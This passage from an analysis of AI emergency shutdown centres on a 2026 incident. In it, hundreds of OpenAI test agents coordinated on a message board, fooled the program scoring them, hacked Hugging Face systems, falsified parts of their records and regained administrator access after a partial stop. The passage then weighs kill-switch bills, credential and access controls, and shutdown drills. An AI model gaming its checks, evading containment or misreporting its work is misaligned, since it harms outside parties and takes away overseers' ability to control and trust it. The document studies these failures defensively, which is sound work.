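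Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, roughly nine a minute. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They worked together to fool the program that scored them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

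These counts are approximate. METR had more than a thousand very long records to read and left much of the reading to AI tools that it described as often unreliable. METR did not investigate how OpenAI responded, so the right-hand column of the table is based largely on OpenAI's own account.

During the attack, the agents went from running a program on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. But if the alarm of 27 June was the first sign, OpenAI had two weeks before the attack began, much longer than it takes to end a test. As at Three Mile Island, the people in charge had enough time to act but did not understand what they were seeing.

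By the cost rule from the resin plant, the on-call staff needed little evidence to stop the run on 27 June. No customers depended on it, and a false stop would have wasted some computing time and delayed the research. The safe state was also simple, because a stopped test, unlike a reactor or an aircraft, doesn't need anyone to keep it cool or flying. But a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Once the staff had traced the alarm to ExploitGym, they may have thought the test explained the alarm, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had an explanation for the hot drain pipe. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

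Stopping the run in June might not have been enough. When OpenAI did stop testing on 5 July, it took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed two days later. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, although the staff who investigated the June alarm had already found such a board. The agents that started a new board on 8 July had been in training while an earlier one existed, and they still tended to look for one another after OpenAI repaired the server. Like the mechanics who released the Lion Air aircraft after flight 043, the people who restarted the tests lacked information that someone else already had.

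Nobody at OpenAI deliberately ended the attack, since nobody there knew about it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and the attack wound down afterwards. METR could not explain why large parts of two batches, which had started at different times, ended together. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. It replaced at least two of the stolen credentials, which worked regardless of who had stolen them. It is unclear from the published accounts how much Hugging Face's response contributed to ending the attack and how much was due to the runs stopping.

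Early on 20 July, after an alarm the day before, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. They stopped ExploitGym, then cut most of the research environment's connections to the internet. By 23 July they had reported shutting down everything that used the model family mainly responsible, and on 25 July they stopped all training and use of that model. On 29 July they shut down one more version, which they had missed because it carried little traffic.

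On 19 July, after the first agents had been stopped, agents running on a different model found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator control inside OpenAI. An emergency stop for agents therefore has to include a search for accounts, files and credentials that another agent could use.

### Who could order a halt

The proposals for emergency shutdown give the decision to different people and require different evidence.

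| Proposal | Who decides | On what grounds | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | One of several listed incidents has happened | A large company's model, or some users' access to it |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | The Secretary of Commerce | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The model's development, release or internal use |
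| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | The company | The company's own judgement | The company's advanced model |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | The person overseeing the system | That person's own judgement | The system they oversee |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts and patterns of use.

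The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a step after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
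- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Interfering with a shutdown is a symptom that officials could establish without knowing its cause, just as nuclear crews can respond to falling pressure before they know where the leak is. The fourth kind is closer to a diagnosis, because someone has to work out which goal the system is pursuing. The second kind requires people to have already died or suffered heavy losses, so an order on that ground could only limit further harm.

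The bill sets no deadline for carrying out a halt. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it had complied "as soon as practicable". It could be fined up to $20 million for each day it violated the order. It would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, whereas the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in 13 hours. Officials could act sooner if they learned of the incident some other way, but the company would usually know first.

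It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the July attack. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. It also concerns technology that companies offer to others, whereas the main model involved was for internal research only. On the other hand, the bill says that red-teaming, or testing a system by attacking it, takes place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's working systems were not part of one. A court might well find that the bill applied, but officials should not have to settle such questions during an attack.

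The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte sponsored, would avoid part of this problem. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that the developer was only using internally, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The Secretary would have to find in writing that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. Officials could therefore act before the harm occurred and finish gathering evidence later. It would be hard to decide that a risk was both imminent and catastrophic, and the agents' messages in early July probably would not have looked like either.

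Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch and would make the developer responsible for deciding when to use it. Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate on 16 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Paul thought an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and the software that doctors use to check prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

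AI companies can shut down an agent faster than a cabinet secretary can, because they run the models and see the alarms first. But a company also bears much of the cost of an unnecessary shutdown, while others may bear much of the harm if it waits. In July, the harm fell on Hugging Face. There is a case for giving both the company and the government the power to shut down an agent, with the company expected to act first and the government able to step in if it does not.

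Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. No official has to determine anything first. Of the four proposals, this comes closest to giving operators the authority to stop a system. But it applies to systems with particular uses, such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure, and not to a research model that a company is testing internally. The EU has postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for most of those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

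The American bills made little progress in the autumn. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reported that two more bills had appeared in the House that month. They were another AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the government's standards institute would write guidance on controlling agents. According to ITPro, it could be months before the president signed any of the proposals.

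American officials have already taken models offline without such a law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive because the government thought the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. The directive led to the shutdown of both models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the block as temporary. Lieu cites the episode in support of his bill, arguing that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. His bill asks the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version.

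None of these proposals would have changed the advice that OpenAI's on-call staff gave on 27 June. The Kill Switch Act would punish a company for disobeying an order, but it would not protect an employee who stops a system on suspicion and turns out to be wrong. The navy's rule for sailors on a carrier's deck gives that protection, and a company could adopt a similar rule for its own tests without waiting for Congress.

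### Cutting off access and testing the stop

Security specialists mostly recommend controls that an organisation can apply to its own agents. The simplest is to give each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who started it, and only the permissions its task requires. An operator can then withdraw one agent's permissions while the others keep working. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests doing this with controls that cloud services already provide.

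Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, recommends passing the agents' requests through a gateway that detects sudden bursts of activity, unusually large data transfers or repeated permission denials. Detecting these signs does not require knowing what an agent is trying to do. Like the price limits that pause a stock exchange, they could trigger an automatic stop. But some harmless work will also produce them, and a hacking test might produce them all day.

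Sherlock also suggests credentials that expire. Suppose every agent's permissions run out after fifteen minutes unless a central service renews them. If an operator turns off renewals, all those permissions will expire within fifteen minutes, even if nobody has a complete list of the agents. Unlike with an ordinary off switch, which someone has to press, the agents stop by default when nobody approves more time. However, a fault in the renewal service would stop every agent at once, including useful ones.

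Expiring credentials limit only the access that the organisation granted. OpenAI's agents also used credentials belonging to outsiders, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn. Hugging Face had to replace its own credentials. An operator who cannot rely on permissions can still cut the agents' network connections, as OpenAI did on 20 July. The agents then keep running but cannot reach anyone else's systems, and this preserves more evidence than shutting everything down.

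A Homeland Security Newswire article proposes that organisations test their emergency shutdown with a *stand-down drill*, in which they order their agents to stop and then check that the agents can no longer reach any systems and have stopped all activity. Organisations should run the drill while the agents are working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. The article argues that agents should have no access to an organisation's systems until they have passed the drill.

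The July incident suggests that the people running such a drill should check the systems the agents were using rather than rely on the agents' own records, since METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. They should also look for jobs that the agents had already handed to other programs, and for accounts or files that would let another agent resume the work. They should check again a few days later, because OpenAI found the last running version of its model six days after reporting that everything in that family was shut down.

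A drill can show that a shutdown procedure fails, but a successful drill is weaker evidence that the procedure will work in an emergency. An agent that follows a routine instruction to stop may behave differently when stopping would prevent it from finishing a task. A drill is more convincing if the operator cuts off the agents' access to tools from outside, because the result depends less on how the model behaves. But even a switch that has worked many times can fail in a case nobody has tried, as with the filter rule at Cloudflare.

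Few organisations seem ready to shut down an AI agent in an emergency. A Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, cited by ITPro, found that 79% of organisations lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The software company's researchers had forecast 60%. Some of these organisations may have an untested switch that would work, so the figure mainly shows how rare testing is.

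### Copies beyond reach and alarms that come too late

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an off switch may not be enough, because AI systems can be spread over many places, people may depend on them, and someone has to detect the danger first. Critics of the American bills raise similar objections, and each has some merit.

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, so anyone shutting it down would first have to find it all. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Marlin, a critic of the Kill Switch Act quoted by Computer Weekly, concluded that the bill "controls providers, not crime", because criminals can use open or foreign models outside the scope of American orders.

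This objection limits what a kill switch can do but does not make it useless. Every agent in the July attack ran on models that OpenAI controlled, and the most capable models are generally available only through their developers. A switch can work for those models if the company knows where all the copies are. OpenAI was late to discover the last version, which shows that finding them all takes some effort. The objection is stronger against treating a switch as protection against AI misuse in general.

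Stopping an AI system is more disruptive when people depend on it. Gary Barlet of Illumio, which sells security software, warned that businesses could lose important processes overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Small companies may suffer most, because they often rely on a single model and cannot afford an alternative. Supporters of a switch reply that companies should list the processes that depend on each model and arrange substitutes for the important ones. The Kill Switch Act would also require officials to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when they write the rules. Preparing for a shutdown makes it less disruptive, so it becomes reasonable to stop a model on weaker evidence. Without preparation, people may be afraid to use the switch at all.

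The size of the halt matters just as much. Suppose a company's agents might be about to cause $20 million of harm, which a halt would prevent. With invented costs for halts of different sizes, the rule from the resin plant gives very different thresholds.

| What the operator stops | Cost of a false stop | Worth stopping if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $2,000 | 0.01% |
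| The whole group of agents | $200,000 | 1% |
| The model, for every customer | $15 million | 75% |

Stopping one agent, as in the first row, disrupts few people, but it prevents the harm only if that agent is causing it, so the operator has to know where the problem is. With 700 agents sharing their discoveries, stopping any one of them would have achieved almost nothing. A wider halt requires less diagnosis but disrupts more people. Stopping the whole group is often a sensible first choice, because operators usually know which job the agents belong to before they know what has gone wrong. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff had traced the alarm to a single evaluation.

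False stops are a more serious problem when a government orders them. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could do a lot of damage in that time if many businesses use the model every hour. Letting an appeal suspend the order would be worse, since a company could then delay every stop, including the necessary ones. Reviewing orders faster and starting with the bill's milder measures would be better remedies.

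Marlin also pointed out that the switch would be a target for criminals, who might seize control of it, forge a shutdown order or demand a ransom for not using it. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make these attacks harder, but it would also delay the response in every real emergency.

The July incident best supports the objection that shutdown can fail because of late detection. As Marlin put it, "You can't shut down what you never saw." OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the attack, but it did not because it was unaware of the attack. A better switch would have made no difference between 11 and 13 July. Staff had seen parts of the problem earlier in the month, and a rule requiring them to stop a test whenever agents communicated without permission might have helped. OpenAI's plans include closer monitoring of its agents' reasoning and a more centralised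 response to incidents, which both address late detection more directly than a switch would.

Some of the critics conclude that limits on access matter more than a switch, because an agent that can't reach an outside system can't harm it, however late anyone notices a problem. Limits also mean there are fewer places to search afterwards for anything the agent left behind. Marlin made a related argument that the switch itself "has to reach what the agent can do and touch, not just its thinking".

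OpenAI had limited its agents' access, but the agents got round the limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In ordinary use, access limits are probably more valuable than emergency shutdown, since they work before anyone has noticed a problem. But they can fail unnoticed, so someone still has to be able to stop the agents.
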